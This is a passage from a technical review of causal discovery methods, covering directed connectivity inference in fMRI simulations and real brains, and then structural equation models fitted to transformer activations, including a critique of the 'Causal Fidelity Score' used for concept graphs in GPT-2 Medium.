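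Those results cover only the direction of connections. Hyvärinen and Smith scored only connections that existed, so they did not penalize a method for drawing arrows between unconnected regions. They also used their knowledge that the simulated signals were mostly positively skewed.

Other scores on these data can mislead in the opposite way. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* reports an AUC of 0.95 for a new method on the 50-region network and 0.55 for Patel's tau. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is chance. But 50 regions make 2,450 ordered pairs, and most of them have no connection in either direction. With 60 one-way connections, a method that found every connected pair and gave both directions the same score would have an AUC of about 0.99. A method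 could therefore reach 0.95 without any information about direction. The AUC also puts Patel's tau at a disadvantage, since it was designed to orient connections rather than detect them.

### Networks with feedback

Only two of the 28 conditions had feedback, although most connections between cortical regions probably run both ways. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues therefore used the same simulator to model 18 networks with loops. Some loops amplified activity and others damped it. Each simulated scan had 500 images, one every 1.2 seconds. For each network, they joined ten randomly chosen scans out of 60 into a series of 5,000 images, and repeated this 60 times. Before joining the scans they subtracted each scan's mean, because two unrelated signals that both happen to be higher in one scan than in another would otherwise look correlated.

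They compared existing methods with FASK and a second new method, Two-Step. Two-Step finds the skeleton, then adjusts the coefficients on it until the errors are as independent as possible. A penalty keeps the coefficients small, so for a loop Two-Step tends to return the solution in which activity settles.

*Precision* is the share of the arrows a method draws that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true arrows that it finds. Averaged over all simulations, several methods had a precision above 80%, and the two new ones also had a recall above 80%. Granger causality found many of the true arrows but had lower precision, because it wrongly drew many connections as two-way. GIMME did poorly on both measures.

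No method was good at finding pairs in which the first region excites the second and the second inhibits the first, because the two effects can cancel in the covariance. If x = ay + e₁ and y = bx + e₂, and the errors are independent with equal variances, the covariance of x and y is proportional to a + b. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 it is zero, so a search for correlated pairs may miss the connection. FASK has an extra check for such cases, but the problem remained.

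The simulations also tested Granger causality with and without the limits of the scanner. With noiseless neural signals sampled every 5 milliseconds, Granger causality recovered every connection and its direction. With BOLD signals from one of the networks, slowing the scanner from one image every 1.2 seconds to one every 3 seconds cut the method's recall by more than 40%. The same change hardly affected FASK or Two-Step, which ignore the order of the images.

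Some methods can recover direction even when the delay of the blood response differs between regions. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* describes a method that relates signals at the same instant and lets the coefficients change over time. In simulations where the delays of connected regions differed by 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, it detected the true direction in 72–77% of cases. With larger differences, it missed more directions but did not infer more reversed ones.

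For a harder test, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues turned to macaques. Other researchers had injected tracers that travel along nerve fibres and mapped 1,615 directed connections among 91 cortical regions. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues simulated scans from this full network and from smaller parts of it:

| Network | Regions | Arrows | FASK precision | FASK recall | Two-Step precision | Two-Step recall |
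|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly thinned | 28 | 52 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Long-range connections | 67 | 161 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Long-range, nine damping loops | 67 | 161 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Full | 91 | 1,615 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

On the full network, almost every arrow that FASK drew was right, but it connected only 17 pairs of regions. Two-Step found over a quarter of the arrows. The methods missed so many arrows partly because the connections were weak. The full network had so many loops that the simulated activity easily grew without limit, so the researchers had to keep most of its coefficients below about 0.07. They suspect that real brains stay stable with stronger connections. In the thinned network, the connections were strong, but precision was lower, probably because the signals were closer to normally distributed.

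These accuracies also depend on enough data and suitable settings. In one ten-region network, FASK needed about 5,000 images to reach its best recall, which is slightly more than the Human Connectome Project collected per person and far more than most studies have. The researchers tuned each method on separate simulated data with known answers, and the best settings differed greatly between networks. For real data, they recommend tuning on simulated scans that resemble one's own, but this requires a reasonable guess about the network one is trying to discover.

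### Assumptions built into the simulator

A simulator can make a method look better than it is by meeting that method's assumptions. In this simulator, the delay between regions is about 50 milliseconds and the inputs last for seconds, so activity spends most of its time near equilibrium. Near equilibrium, the model reduces to a linear SEM, as in the derivation by Razi and Friston, who doubt that real fMRI meets this condition. The inputs serve as the error terms, which are independent because each region's input switches separately. They are also strongly skewed. An input that is on 20% of the time has a skewness of 1.5, compared with zero for a normal distribution. Before the simulator applies the blood response and adds noise, its signals therefore come close to satisfying the assumptions of LiNGAM and the skewness measures.

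Hyvärinen and Smith's skewness measure was barely better than guessing in a separate simulation whose errors had frequent extreme values but no skew. Researchers still disagree about how far real BOLD signals depart from a normal distribution. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues found statistically significant skewness in the human data they used. But with enough images, even slight skewness becomes significant, so this doesn't establish that real signals are as informative as simulated ones.

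Giving each region a separate input also removes most hidden common causes. In the brain, the thalamus, the senses, arousal and breathing can all affect many regions at once. Hyvärinen and Smith added a hidden common cause to simulated networks of four variables, and all the methods they tested got worse by a similar amount as it became stronger. But they don't list the fMRI conditions with shared inputs or a whole-brain signal among the difficult ones, so a limited amount of sharing may not be a serious problem. Two-Step can in theory handle hidden common causes, but Sanchez-Romero and colleagues did not test this, and none of their other methods has that guarantee.

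The bias can also work against a method. *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI* argues that simulated data contain only the type of interaction that the researcher put in, so a method designed to detect another type will fail simply because that type is absent. Bielczyk and colleagues note that the simulator uses DCM's own model of the brain, so comparing DCM with other methods on these data would unfairly favor DCM.

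Failure in the simulations is more informative than success, because the simulated networks were sparse and the noise was low compared with real recordings. If a method can't determine the direction of connections in these simulations, given a realistic amount of data that meets its assumptions, it is unlikely to do so in a real scan.

### Recordings from real brains

A task provides one known direction, from the stimulus to the brain. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues used scans of nine people who judged whether pairs of words rhymed. They combined the signals from eight brain regions with a variable for the timing of the task, smoothed to resemble a blood response. FASK and Two-Step both inferred connections from this variable to the brain regions and none in the opposite direction. In the left hemisphere, both also found influence from the visual cortex to the frontal lobe and then to the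 parietal lobe, a plausible order for reading words and comparing their sounds.

This check is useful but easy to pass. The task variable has no measurement noise, while the brain signals do, and some pairwise measures tend to treat the better-measured variable as the cause. Correctly directing an arrow out of the task variable is therefore weak evidence that a method can direct arrows between two noisy regions. The result also depended on pooling the scans. On the nine individual scans, each with 160 images, FASK hardly ever found the arrow from the task to the left visual cortex, while Two-Step found it in seven.

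The same researchers analyzed resting scans from 23 people, covering seven regions in and around the hippocampus in each hemisphere. They formed 23 random groups of ten people, pooled the scans within each group, and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 48% of the groups. In the left hemisphere, the two methods produced similar diagrams that largely agreed with anatomy. However, both missed the perforant pathway, the main route into the hippocampus from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. They also gave opposite directions for one connection, so at least one method was wrong about it, unless the connection runs both ways.

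The researchers chose the 48% threshold to maximise agreement with anatomy, so that agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Many of these regions are also connected in both directions, so anatomy can seldom rule out an arrow. A fibre tract may carry little influence while a person rests, so omitting it from the model isn't clearly an error.

An experiment on rats with a genetic form of epilepsy had a better standard of comparison. Researchers recorded fMRI from three regions (part of the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the striatum), and they also recorded electrical activity with electrodes inside the brain, which are fast enough to show which way activity spreads. According to *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging*, Patel's tau did no better than chance on these data, whether or not the researchers first removed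 the estimated blood response. DCM and Granger causality found the correct directions for the group after they removed this response.

This result nearly reverses the ranking from the 28 simulated conditions, where Patel's tau did best on direction and Granger causality performed at chance. Three regions in epileptic rats are too few to establish a new ranking, and seizures may be unusually easy to follow over time. But the result suggests that a method's ranking in one set of simulations may not hold in real brains.

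Stimulating the middle region of a chain would be a more direct test, because only the downstream region should respond. Dubois et al. combined electrical stimulation of the human brain with fMRI, which makes such a test more feasible. However, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues judge that these experiments come close to comparing models inferred from fMRI with the local effects of stimulation, but don't actually make that comparison. A full comparison would require researchers to fit the diagram to scans without stimulation, then stimulate each region in turn and check the predicted responses. Where connections run both ways, the regions on either side might both respond, so the test would also have to compare the sizes of the responses.

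Outside neuroscience, it is easier to assemble real measurements with known causal directions. Hyvärinen and Smith tested their methods on 81 pairs of variables from one such collection. The linear methods did hardly better than chance, because many of the relationships were strongly nonlinear. The best method that allowed nonlinear effects got the direction right for 69% of the pairs, even though each pair was a separate problem rather than part of a network.

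### Activity and wiring in recent simulations

Two recent studies examine how much a network's activity reveals about its wiring. *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model predicts emergence and structure* simulated the mouse cortex using its known directed connections, and compared this model with one in which every connection was equally strong in both directions. When both models were fitted to real scans, the directed one was no better at reproducing the pattern of correlations between regions, though it did better on some other features of the data. The correlations may therefore hardly depend on the directions of the connections, even in a model that uses the true directions.

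Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, used simulated spike times instead of fMRI signals. They simulated 512 neurons in 64 small clusters and recorded every spike for 200 seconds, varying the average length of the nerve fibres, the strength of excitation and the amount of random input. They then scored each possible directed connection with a form of transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past helps predict another's activity and does not assume linear effects. They kept only connections that scored well above average.

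With the strictest threshold, the best precision was between 43% and 53%, depending on fibre length. Only 1–4% of the possible connections existed, so this was far better than guessing, but about half of the inferred connections were still false. A looser threshold recovered up to 90% of the real connections, but fewer than one in four inferred connections were real. The method used exact spike times from every neuron, with no blood response to blur them. An fMRI study has none of these advantages, although its task is coarser because it infers connections between regions instead of single neurons.

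Accuracy depended heavily on the network's activity. When excitation was strong and random input weak, most of the neurons fired together in bursts, and the method could not distinguish direct influences from indirect ones. When random input dominated, the neurons' effects on each other were hard to detect. Reconstruction was generally best between these extremes, where activity was most varied, although the relationship between accuracy and variety was weak in networks with very short fibres. The same wiring can therefore produce different inferred connections when only the activity changes. Barjuan and colleagues warn against treating inferred connections as a substitute for anatomical ones. Their result also complicates the common practice of comparing fitted paths between tasks or between patients and healthy people, because a difference in overall excitation or noise could look like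 a difference in connections.

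## What a network's known order of computation settles

In fMRI, much of the work goes into finding out which way each connection points. A transformer calculates its activations in a fixed order, so researchers know that no connection can run from a later activation to an earlier one. This rules out equivalent models that differ only in the direction of their connections. But the order doesn't show whether a particular connection exists or how strong it is, and inferences from covariances can still be wrong about both.

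### The forward pass as a structural model

A structural model separates *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside, from *endogenous* variables, whose values follow from other variables in the model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat a language model's input text as exogenous and all its activations and outputs as endogenous. The equations given earlier for the residual stream serve as the structural equations. Unlike the equations of the usual SEM, most of them are nonlinear and none has an error term. They need no error term because nothing inside the network is random, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes for a small example network.

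*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) contains an early proof that any feedforward network has such a structural model. It also shows that substituting each layer's functions into the next removes the hidden layers, so that the outputs depend directly on the inputs. Similarly, a researcher who records the full residual stream at layers 3 and 8 has a valid model in which the arrows from layer 3 to layer 8 represent all the computation in between.

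Researchers know every weight in a neural network, but McGrath and colleagues point out that the parameters are extremely numerous and have no obvious meaning. Testing whether one neuron affects another is also uninformative, because intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture (*The Tangled Web They Weave*, 2026). An SEM is useful here only if it can pick out the few large influences.

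### Which arrows are possible

An activation can affect another only if it comes from an earlier layer and from the same token position or an earlier one. The rule for positions comes from the *causal mask*, which stops attention from reading later tokens. For the residual stream after each layer, this gives:

| A's layer | A's position | Possible arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than B's | Same as B's | A → B |
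| Earlier than B's | Earlier than B's | A → B |
| Earlier than B's | Later than B's | None |
| Same as B's | Any | None |

A 12-layer model processing ten tokens has 120 combinations of layer and position, which make 7,140 pairs. An arrow is possible in 3,630 of these pairs, and only in one direction. In the other 3,510, neither activation can affect the other. Within a layer, attention usually runs before the feed-forward network, so researchers who record both have a finer order.

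Two features at the same layer and position therefore have no direct arrow between them, however strongly they correlate. Their correlation must come from shared earlier causes or from an overlap in what they measure. *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* (Shen and Cremers, 2020) builds the same idea into a probabilistic model of a network in which the units of a layer are independent of each other given the layers that feed into them.

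### Why a known order makes the coefficients identifiable

Statisticians call this type of information *tiered background knowledge*. It assigns each variable to a tier and forbids arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. It is usually used in studies that follow people over many years where, for example, adult health can't affect childhood diet. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) examines how much tiers add to a partly directed graph.

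In one of their examples, seven variables in three tiers have seven connections, and the data alone determine the direction of only two. The order of the tiers determines two more, because a connection between tiers must point forward. Two others are then determined because reversing them would create a new unshielded collider. Only a connection within the first tier remains ambiguous. If the tiers are a transformer's layers, direct connections within a tier are impossible, so no direction is ambiguous.

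Bang and Didelez stress that tiers can rule out an influence but can't establish one. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) likewise notes that tiers have no effect on which variables are connected. Data are needed to find those connections and estimate their coefficients.

Number the variables in order, so that each one depends only on those before it:

$$y_i = \sum_{j<i} K_{ij}\,y_j + e_i$$

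The earlier variables contain only earlier errors. If the errors are independent, $e_i$ is therefore independent of every variable on the right-hand side, which is exactly what ordinary regression requires. The coefficients are

$$K_{i,<i} = \Sigma_{i,<i}\,\big(\Sigma_{<i,<i}\big)^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_{i,<i}$ holds the covariances of $y_i$ with the earlier variables and $\Sigma_{<i,<i}$ holds the covariances among those variables. Everything on the right can be estimated from data, so the coefficients are identified.

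For example, the correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 from the earlier three-region chain fit six fully connected diagrams equally well. Knowing that A comes before B and B before C leaves only the original chain with an added arrow from A to C.

Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, use this result to replace the search for a diagram of *p* variables with *p* − 1 separate regressions. They add a *lasso* penalty, proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets weak coefficients to zero. They show that the plain lasso finds the correct arrows only under strict conditions, and that an adaptive version, which penalises a coefficient less if a preliminary estimate of it was large, does so under milder conditions.

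*Inferring large graphs using l1-penalized likelihood* (2015) calls a known order "an unrealistic assumption in many applications", but in a transformer the program sets the order. Yin, Wei and colleagues rely on this order when they fit linear models to activations in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). They point out that their method is immune to a problem Reisach and colleagues found in simulated benchmarks, where methods found directions by sorting variables by variance. It is immune because the known order already determines the direction of every connection.

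The order also helps researchers choose control variables. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (Bang and Didelez, 2025) proves that if controlling for some set of variables makes A and B independent, then at least one such set contains no variable that comes after both. Researchers can therefore leave out features from layers after both A and B, which also avoids controlling for a common effect of the two.

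Identifying the coefficients in this way requires linear effects, independent errors and a record of every common cause. It also requires an invertible covariance matrix for the predictors, and Shojaie and Michailidis note that the matrix is invertible if every variable has some error variance of its own. A transformer can violate all of these conditions.

### A missing cause and an exact copy

Suppose an early feature U has variance 1. A later feature A equals U plus independent variation of variance 1, and a still later feature B equals U. The covariance of A and B is then 1 and the variance of A is 2, so regressing B on A gives a slope of 0.5. An arrow from A to B is consistent with the order of computation, and A accounts for half of the variance of B. But the network computes B from U alone, so changing A would not change B. Adding U to the regression gives the correct coefficients,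 1 for U and 0 for A.

Without U, more data would only make the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. The algorithm that Bang and Didelez analyze for data with hidden variables would use the order to rule out an arrow from B to A, but would leave open whether A drives B or a hidden variable drives both. Stronger conclusions require assuming that no hidden variable affects two different tiers, an assumption Bang and Didelez call "often implausible".

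Recording U imperfectly solves only part of the problem. If the recorded version of U contains independent noise, the regression gives some of its weight to A:

| Noise variance in the record of U | Coefficient for U | Coefficient for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| U not recorded | – | 0.50 |

Even when the researcher has recorded every cause and knows the order, the coefficients may not be identified. If A copies U exactly, then B equals $w_U$U + $w_A$A for any two weights that sum to 1, such as 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. The variances and covariances of U and A are all 1, so their covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and no inverse.

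A penalty makes the software return an answer, but which answer it returns has little to do with the network. Penalising the squared coefficients gives 0.5 to each feature. The lasso penalises all non-negative pairs that sum to 1 equally, so the result depends on details of the algorithm. If A were twice U instead of an exact copy, the lasso would put all the weight on A, because a coefficient of 0.5 on A has the same effect as a coefficient of 1 on U and incurs a smaller penalty.

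Near-copies make the coefficients imprecise. Suppose A differs from U by independent variation of variance 0.01, and the unexplained part of B has variance 1. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of A's coefficient is about 0.32. If the independent variation in A had variance 1, the standard error would be about 0.03. The near-copy would need 100 times as many samples to reach the same precision.

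### Why transformers produce such cases

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever layer 4 writes is still there at layers 5 and 6 unless a later layer cancels it. A feature in layer 5 may therefore be almost identical to one in layer 4, and both may predict a feature in layer 6 about equally well. The stream also carries contributions from components that the researcher hasn't recorded. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the assumption of no missing causes only approximately true.

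Components in the same layer share inputs. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured correlations between attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They report that correlations within a layer are inflated by orders of magnitude because all its heads read the same stream. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, heads also come in groups of four that share some of their weights. The average absolute correlation was 0.36 between heads in the same group and 0.18 between heads from different groups in the same layer, although no head in a layer can affect another.

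To reduce the effect of shared input, Li and colleagues remove whatever the length of the residual vector can predict. This is similar to removing the whole-brain signal from an fMRI scan. But the length is a single number for each token, and two heads can share more specific information. If both respond to French text, for example, they may remain correlated after the correction.

The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is another hidden cause. If it contains some of U, the regression will behave as in the table above. The features also can't all vary freely. In GPT-2 Small, Yin and colleagues used 32,768 features per layer, all computed from a residual vector of 768 numbers. They had 8,551 sentences, so a regression on all the features of one layer has more predictors than samples. Infinitely many sets of coefficients would typically fit the data perfectly,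 even if no two features were copies of each other.

The activations contain no noise, so Yin and colleagues interpret the errors in a linear model of them as *linearization error*, the difference between the network's computation and its best linear approximation. This error can depend entirely on the recorded causes.

Suppose that feature A has a distribution symmetric around zero. A later feature C is the absolute value of A, and a feature B, later than C, equals A when A is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes B directly from A. But B also equals 0.5A + 0.5C, so a regression of B on A and C fits perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.5 for each. This suggests that C contributes half of the influence on B, although setting C to another value would not change B. The regression omits no cause of B, and the only mistake is assuming that A's effect is linear.

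Later layers may also compensate for changes in earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a feature *x* that equals the input *u*, and a later variable *y* = *x* + *f*. In their *erasure* model, *f* is −*x*, so the two effects of *x* on *y* cancel, which violates faithfulness. In their *self-repair* model, *f* is zero as long as *x* equals *u*, but becomes *u* if an intervention changes *x*. On ordinary inputs, *x* and *y* are identical, so regressing *y* on *x* gives a slope of 1, yet *y* still equals *u* when *x* is set to zero.

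These toy models are extreme, but McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they disrupted an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost support for the model's top-ranked next token. A slope fitted to undisturbed activations can't reveal a backup that operates only after a disturbance.

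### Causal discovery with deterministic relations

Standard methods for finding causal graphs perform badly on deterministic variables, even when the graph is simple. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example X → Y → Z, where Y is an exact function of X. Controlling for X makes Y and Z independent, since X contains all the information in Y. Controlling for Y makes X and Z independent, as in any chain. The PC algorithm deletes a connection whenever it finds such an independence, so it removes both the X–Z and Y–Z connections and leaves Z isolated.

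Knowing that X comes first and Z last would not prevent this mistake, because the algorithm deletes the connections before it considers their directions. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) describes the general problem that deterministic relations can make two variables independent even when the graph contains an open path between them.

Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, explain that most methods require each variable to have a source of variation that no other variable receives directly. They require only that an effect contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks, so a variable can be an exact function of several others. Their method first separates the signals into independent sources, for example with the independent component analysis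 that LiNGAM uses. If y contains every source in x and at least one more, then x may be a cause of y, but y can't be a cause of x.

With some further conditions, this identifies the whole graph, even with certain hidden causes. But an exact copy fails the weaker requirement too, because it contains the same sources as the original. Yang and colleagues confirm that when there are only two variables and one is an exact linear function of the other, we can't determine the direction from the data. In a transformer, the order of computation gives the direction, but we still can't tell from the data whether a later feature uses the original or the copy.

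One response is to look for connections between groups of variables rather than between individual variables. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) considers groups of nearly indistinguishable variables, such as measurements at neighbouring points on a weather map. Faithfulness can hold between groups even when it fails within them. For a transformer, this suggests merging a feature's copies from different layers into one node before fitting the graph. The result could show that at least one copy matters, but not which layer it is in.

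Interventions can answer the more detailed question, because setting A to a value that differs from U separates the copy from the original. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) presents a method that learns graphs from interventions, and calls interventional data the only way to identify deterministic variables. The method worked in tests on graphs in which most variables were deterministic.

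### Averages, generated text and loops

The simple order applies to separate activations in a single forward pass over a fixed text. Yin and colleagues average each activation over all the tokens of a prompt, which gives one sample per prompt. Averaging preserves the layer order, since nothing in layer 8 can affect layer 3 at any position, but it discards the order of positions. If feature A is active only on the last token and feature B, in a later layer, is active only on the first, A can't affect B. Their averages may still correlate across prompts and produce an arrow from A to B, which the layer order permits.

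Averages over a text's tokens can also correlate just because texts differ in length. Suppose two features are each active on one token per text, always with a value of 10. Their averages are both 1 in a ten-token text and 0.5 in a twenty-token text. Across a mixture of these texts, the averages have a correlation of 1, even though neither feature's response changes.

The relation between an average and its parts is also deterministic. *Factored space models* (2024) considers a variable Z that depends on the mean of several values. The values provide no further information about Z once the mean is known, and the mean provides none once the values are known. No ordinary causal graph represents both facts exactly. The effect of changing an average may also be unclear. Raising the average over a ten-token text by 0.1 could mean adding 1 at one position or 0.1 at every position, and a nonlinear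 network may respond differently to each.

When a language model generates text, late layers can influence early ones, because the model adds each token it chooses to its input. For example, layer 10 at position 5 can affect which token the model chooses for position 6, and that token affects layer 2 at position 6. If each feature has a separate node at each position, the graph still has no loops, because influence only runs forward through the text. But if a researcher uses one node per feature for a whole response, the graph can have loops, because features in layers 2 and 10 can affect each other.

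Feeding the finished response through the same model again doesn't remove this problem, because the late features helped choose the words. Random sampling of tokens adds some independent variation. In the framework of McGrath and colleagues, it is an extra exogenous variable, like the noise in a diffusion model. But it can affect later activations only through the chosen token, so it doesn't give each feature its own error term.

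Recurrent networks, which feed activations back into the same layer, also appear to contain loops. Shen and Cremers remove the loops by copying the network for each time step. In a simple recurrent layer, any unit can affect any unit of that layer at the next step, while in another design each unit receives only its own previous value. The same approach can be used for a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times. Layer 5 on the first pass can affect layer 3 on the second, so the order has to include the pass as well as the layer, and averaging over passes would bring the loop back.

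### Computation order and causes in the world

The order of computation applies to activations, which are not the same as the concepts people associate with them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both true. Each of its two hidden neurons mixes the two inputs, but rotating the pair of neuron values by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that each match one input exactly. The neurons and the rotated coordinates belong to the same layer, so the order gives no reason to prefer either set of variables.

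Even when features track concepts well, an arrow between two of them need not match a causal relation in the world. In the sentence "The street was wet because it had rained", the rain caused the street to be wet. But "wet" comes before "rained", so a feature active on "wet" can influence one active on "rained" and not the reverse. An arrow from the wet-street feature to the rain feature could correctly describe how the model predicts the next word, since a wet street is evidence of rain, but it would be false as a description of the weather. McGrath and colleagues similarly say that treating a network as a causal model doesn't imply that it has learned a causal model of its training data.

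In some data, such as time series, token order matches the order of events. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict the next values of several variables in a time series, then inferred which variables drive which others from how sensitive each prediction was to earlier values. They prove that an accurate model reveals the true graph if faithfulness holds, the model's input goes back far enough, no variable affects another within the same time step, and hidden causes create no false dependencies. The arrows in their graph connect variables in the data, whereas the arrows in an SEM fitted to activations connect parts of the network. In ordinary text, token order may not match the order of events, because writers often mention an effect before its cause.

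## Directed graphs fitted to features of a single layer

Researchers have fitted directed graphs to the features of a single transformer layer. These graphs describe real statistical dependencies between the features. But features in the same layer can't affect each other, so an edge must mean something other than one feature influencing the other.

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, set out to show how concepts interact while GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model, works on reasoning questions. They took 300 questions from each of three benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA) and averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over each prompt. For each benchmark they trained an SAE with 256 features on these averages, keeping only the 13 most active features per prompt. They then selected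 the 64 features that were active most often and fitted a linear SEM by minimising

$$\|C - CW\|_F^2 + 0.02\,\|W\|_1 + 0.05\,h(W)$$

*C* has a row for each prompt and a column for each feature. $W_{ij}$ is the coefficient on the arrow from feature *i* to feature *j*, so *W* is laid out like the transpose of the matrix *K* used earlier. The first term is the squared prediction error, the second favours few arrows, and *h* penalises loops with the same function as NOTEARS. The resulting graphs have 226 arrows for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA. If the graphs have no loops, the arrows connect 11–13% of all feature pairs.

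The graphs may still contain loops. The final value of *h* was about 0.0005 in each graph, which Meherab and colleagues treat as zero. For two features connected in both directions, with coefficients *a* and *b*, *h* is approximately (*ab*)², so a pair with 0.15 in each direction would be enough to produce that value. Both connections would count as arrows, because Meherab and colleagues count any coefficient above 0.01 when they evaluate the graph.

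The graph is also fitted to little data. With 13 active features per prompt, the 64 selected features are each active on an average of between 15 and 61 of the 300 prompts. The SAE's training also penalised covariances between features, so the graph describes the covariances that remained despite this penalty.

Meherab and colleagues describe the LogiQA graph as the most chain-like and consider this consistent with sequential deduction. But LogiQA stores its passages in a separate field, and the prompts they used from it contained almost no words. The model did not receive the passages, so deduction from them can hardly have produced the chain.

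All the arrows in the graph are false as predictions about interventions on GPT-2, because changing an activation at layer 12 affects only later layers. Adding one feature's direction to the residual stream and running the SAE again may change another feature, if the second feature's encoder weights point in a similar direction. This happens because the two features are overlapping measurements of the same vector, so it doesn't show that one influences the other.

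### The Causal Fidelity Score

To test the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduced the *Causal Fidelity Score* (CFS). It compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 features chosen at random. For each feature *i*, they set its activations to zero and measure the average change in the features it points to:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\Big\| [CW]_{\cdot j}\big|_{c_i=0} - [CW]_{\cdot j} \Big\|_1$$

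$D_i$ is the set of features that receive an arrow from *i* with a coefficient above 0.01. The score is the average ratio of a selected feature's Δ to a random feature's Δ. Values of Δ below 0.001 for random features are raised to 0.001, and ratios above 10 are lowered to 10.

The quantity that changes here is *CW*, the prediction of the fitted model. Since *CW* is a weighted sum, setting feature *i* to zero removes exactly the term $C_{ni}W_{ij}$ from prompt *n*. Activations are never negative, so adding up the absolute changes gives

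$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_n C_{ni}\Big)\times \big(\text{mean of } W_{ij} \text{ over } j \in D_i\big)$$

The "ablation effect" is thus a feature's total activation multiplied by its average outgoing coefficient. Calculating it doesn't require running GPT-2, so the score doesn't depend on how the model would respond to an actual ablation. The score cannot confirm the arrows, because the calculation assumes they are correct.

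| How the 20 features were chosen | Average CFS |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the fitted graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance | 3.38 |
| Highest activation | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

The formula also explains this ranking. Features with high activation or variance tend to have a large total activation, which raises Δ. Features with many outgoing arrows always have a Δ above zero, while some random features have no outgoing arrows at all. For example, if a selected feature has a total activation of 100 and two outgoing arrows of 0.2 and 0.4, its Δ is 30. Compared with a feature that has no outgoing arrows, the ratio is 30/0.001, or 30,000, which counts as 10. If both arrows were reversed, the two features that used to receive them would each have an outgoing arrow and would probably also score 10 in the same comparison. A high score therefore doesn't depend on the arrows pointing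 the right way.

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap because random features often have no outgoing arrows, and they suggest drawing the random features only from features that have at least one. If 40% of the random features had none, comparisons with them would alone contribute 4 of the 5.65 points.

The formula can also give random selection an expected score well above 1. Suppose a fifth of the features have no outgoing arrows and we compare two features chosen at random. In 16% of comparisons, only the second feature has none, and these comparisons add 1.6 to the average. In another 64%, both have outgoing arrows, and their average ratio is at least 1. Random selection should therefore score at least 2.2 on average. The reported score is 1.032 on all three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with many of the random features having no outgoing arrows.

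The method in the table's second row, labelled as a version of ROME, only ranks features by variance, as Meherab and colleagues explain. The original ROME locates facts in a language model by intervening on its activations. The table therefore compares four ways of picking features from one fitted matrix. The very small P values show that the difference between them is consistent, but provide no further evidence about GPT-2.

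### How feature scale can set the arrows

Least-squares graph learning tends to point arrows from variables that vary less to variables that vary more, so a change of units can reverse the arrows. The published objective doesn't put the features on a common scale. It also has no intercept and doesn't subtract the means, so the relevant scale is a feature's average squared activation rather than its variance.

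Features for broad and narrow concepts give a simple example. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) simulates hierarchies such as golden retrievers being a type of dog, using narrow features that can be active only when the broad one is. Suppose a "dog" feature is active on 10% of prompts and a "retriever" feature on 2%, always together with "dog". The table shows the total squared error per prompt for each direction of the connection between them.

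| Activation when active | retriever → dog | dog → retriever | Least squares chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 0.100 | 0.116 | retriever → dog |
| 3 for retriever, 1 for dog | 0.260 | 0.244 | dog → retriever |

The rows use the same prompts and language model and differ only in the scale of an SAE feature, which is partly a convention. For a single pair of features, the lasso penalty doesn't change which direction is chosen, because it reduces the benefit of both directions by the same proportion.

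The missing intercept can also create arrows between unrelated features. If two independent features are each active on 20% of prompts, with a value of 1, they are active together on 4%. Regressing one on the other without an intercept gives a slope of 0.04/0.20, or 0.2, before the penalty. With the means subtracted, the slope would be zero.

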